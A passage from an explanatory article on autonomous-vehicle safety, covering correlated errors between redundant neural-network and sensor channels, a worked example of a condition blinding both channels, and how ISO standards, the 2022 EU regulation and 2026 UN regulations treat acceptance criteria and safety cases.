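The correlation was highest, close to 1, in the eighth of the images where the networks were most certain, and about 0.25 in the eighth where they were least certain. There were probably few errors among the most certain images, and some of those may have been due to wrong labels. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two confident networks as strong evidence.

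Training the networks to make different errors had limited success. A strong penalty on shared errors reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. A mild penalty improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Giving the networks different inputs helped more. Gottschalk and colleagues took three-dimensional models of handwritten digits and showed each of five networks a view from a different angle, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation fell considerably, to about 0.25. Because of the remaining correlation, all five networks were still wrong on about 3% of the digits, about 30 times the rate of about 0.1% expected for independent networks with the same accuracies.

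They caution that these results don't directly apply to camera, radar and lidar. Those sensors use different physical effects, so their errors may well be less correlated than those of rotated digits. Radar, for instance, works in fog that badly affects both a camera and a lidar. But the sensors' errors can still be correlated for other reasons. If people label the data for all three sensors by looking at the camera images, a pedestrian they overlook will be unlabeled in all three training sets. Every channel could also fail on a type of road user that is absent from the data.

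A manufacturer could try to prove that the correlation in its own system is low. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly. This is because the correlation depends on how often both channels fail together, the rare event the manufacturer had hoped to avoid measuring.

### One condition that blinds both channels

Suppose two channels each miss 1 in 1,000 obstacles. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle once in a million times. Now suppose that a particular condition, such as low sun on a wet road, affects 1 in 10,000 obstacles and blinds both channels. If each channel's overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000, it misses 9 in 10,000 obstacles outside this condition. The joint miss rate is then

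$$0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.0009^2 \approx 0.000101,$$

or about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate for independent channels. The correlation between the channels' errors is only 0.1, much lower than in any of the pairs of networks above. Separate tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because each channel has exactly the miss rate that its manufacturer claims.

Making the channels perfect in all other conditions would hardly change the result, and neither would adding a third channel with the same weakness. A much worse sensor with a different weakness would help more. If a third channel independently misses one obstacle in ten but works equally well in low sun, the joint miss rate falls to about 1 in 100,000. But because any channel can make the car brake, each one also adds its own false alarms. Requiring two of the three channels to agree would limit these, but the car would then fail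 to brake when low sun blinds the first two channels, even if the third detects the obstacle.

Engineers can look for such conditions by running both channels on the same random obstacles and counting joint misses. In this example, a sample of 30,000 obstacles has a 95% chance of including at least one that both channels miss. That is usually enough to disprove a claimed joint miss rate of one in a million, but confirming the claim would take three million obstacles without a joint miss. The obstacle labels must not depend on either channel.

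Such a test is unlikely to find much rarer conditions. If overturned lorries in fog make up one obstacle in a million and both channels always miss them, the joint miss rate rises only from about one in a million to two in a million, but the second channel provides no protection in that situation.

### What standards and regulators accept

ISO 21448, a companion standard to ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian. It requires manufacturers to find as many unsafe scenarios as they can, reduce the risk in those, and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard doesn't specify numerical acceptance criteria, so manufacturers must set their own. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the principles of both standards to AI components. It requires a structured argument that the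 component is safe enough, supported by evidence about its data, tests and behaviour in use.

The European regulation of 2022 gives the figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour in a footnote, as an "indicative" criterion that "could be considered" when a manufacturer brings a system to market, though it is sometimes read as a limit. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving*, a guide from the Commission's research centre, confirm that the regulation sets no specific acceptance criterion and call the footnote merely one example. They suggest deaths per kilometre or per trip as alternatives.

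Even if a manufacturer adopted the number, it would struggle to show by driving that its cars meet it. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 900 million kilometres, about twice the distance Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver.

The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is mainly a marginal standard, but the regulation also sets requirements for named situations. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crosses at no more than 5 km/h. Manufacturers must also generate further scenarios that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations. A March 2026 amendment (European Commission, 2026) added detail on how a manufacturer's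 safety management must extend to suppliers and other organisations that help develop or run the system.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One is a UN Regulation, which is binding on the countries that apply it. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into national law. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. According to a notice dated 30 July 2026 from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

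The two drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a set of claims about the vehicle, each supported by arguments and evidence. The manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or a designated assessor reviews the case (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

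This lets manufacturers use guard conditions, redundant channels and physical arguments that no fixed test could capture, but the assessor must judge the assumptions behind them. If a safety case multiplies the miss rates of a camera and a radar to reach a combined rate of one in a million, the assessor needs to know how often both missed the same object in the same test, and which conditions affecting both sensors the engineers looked for.
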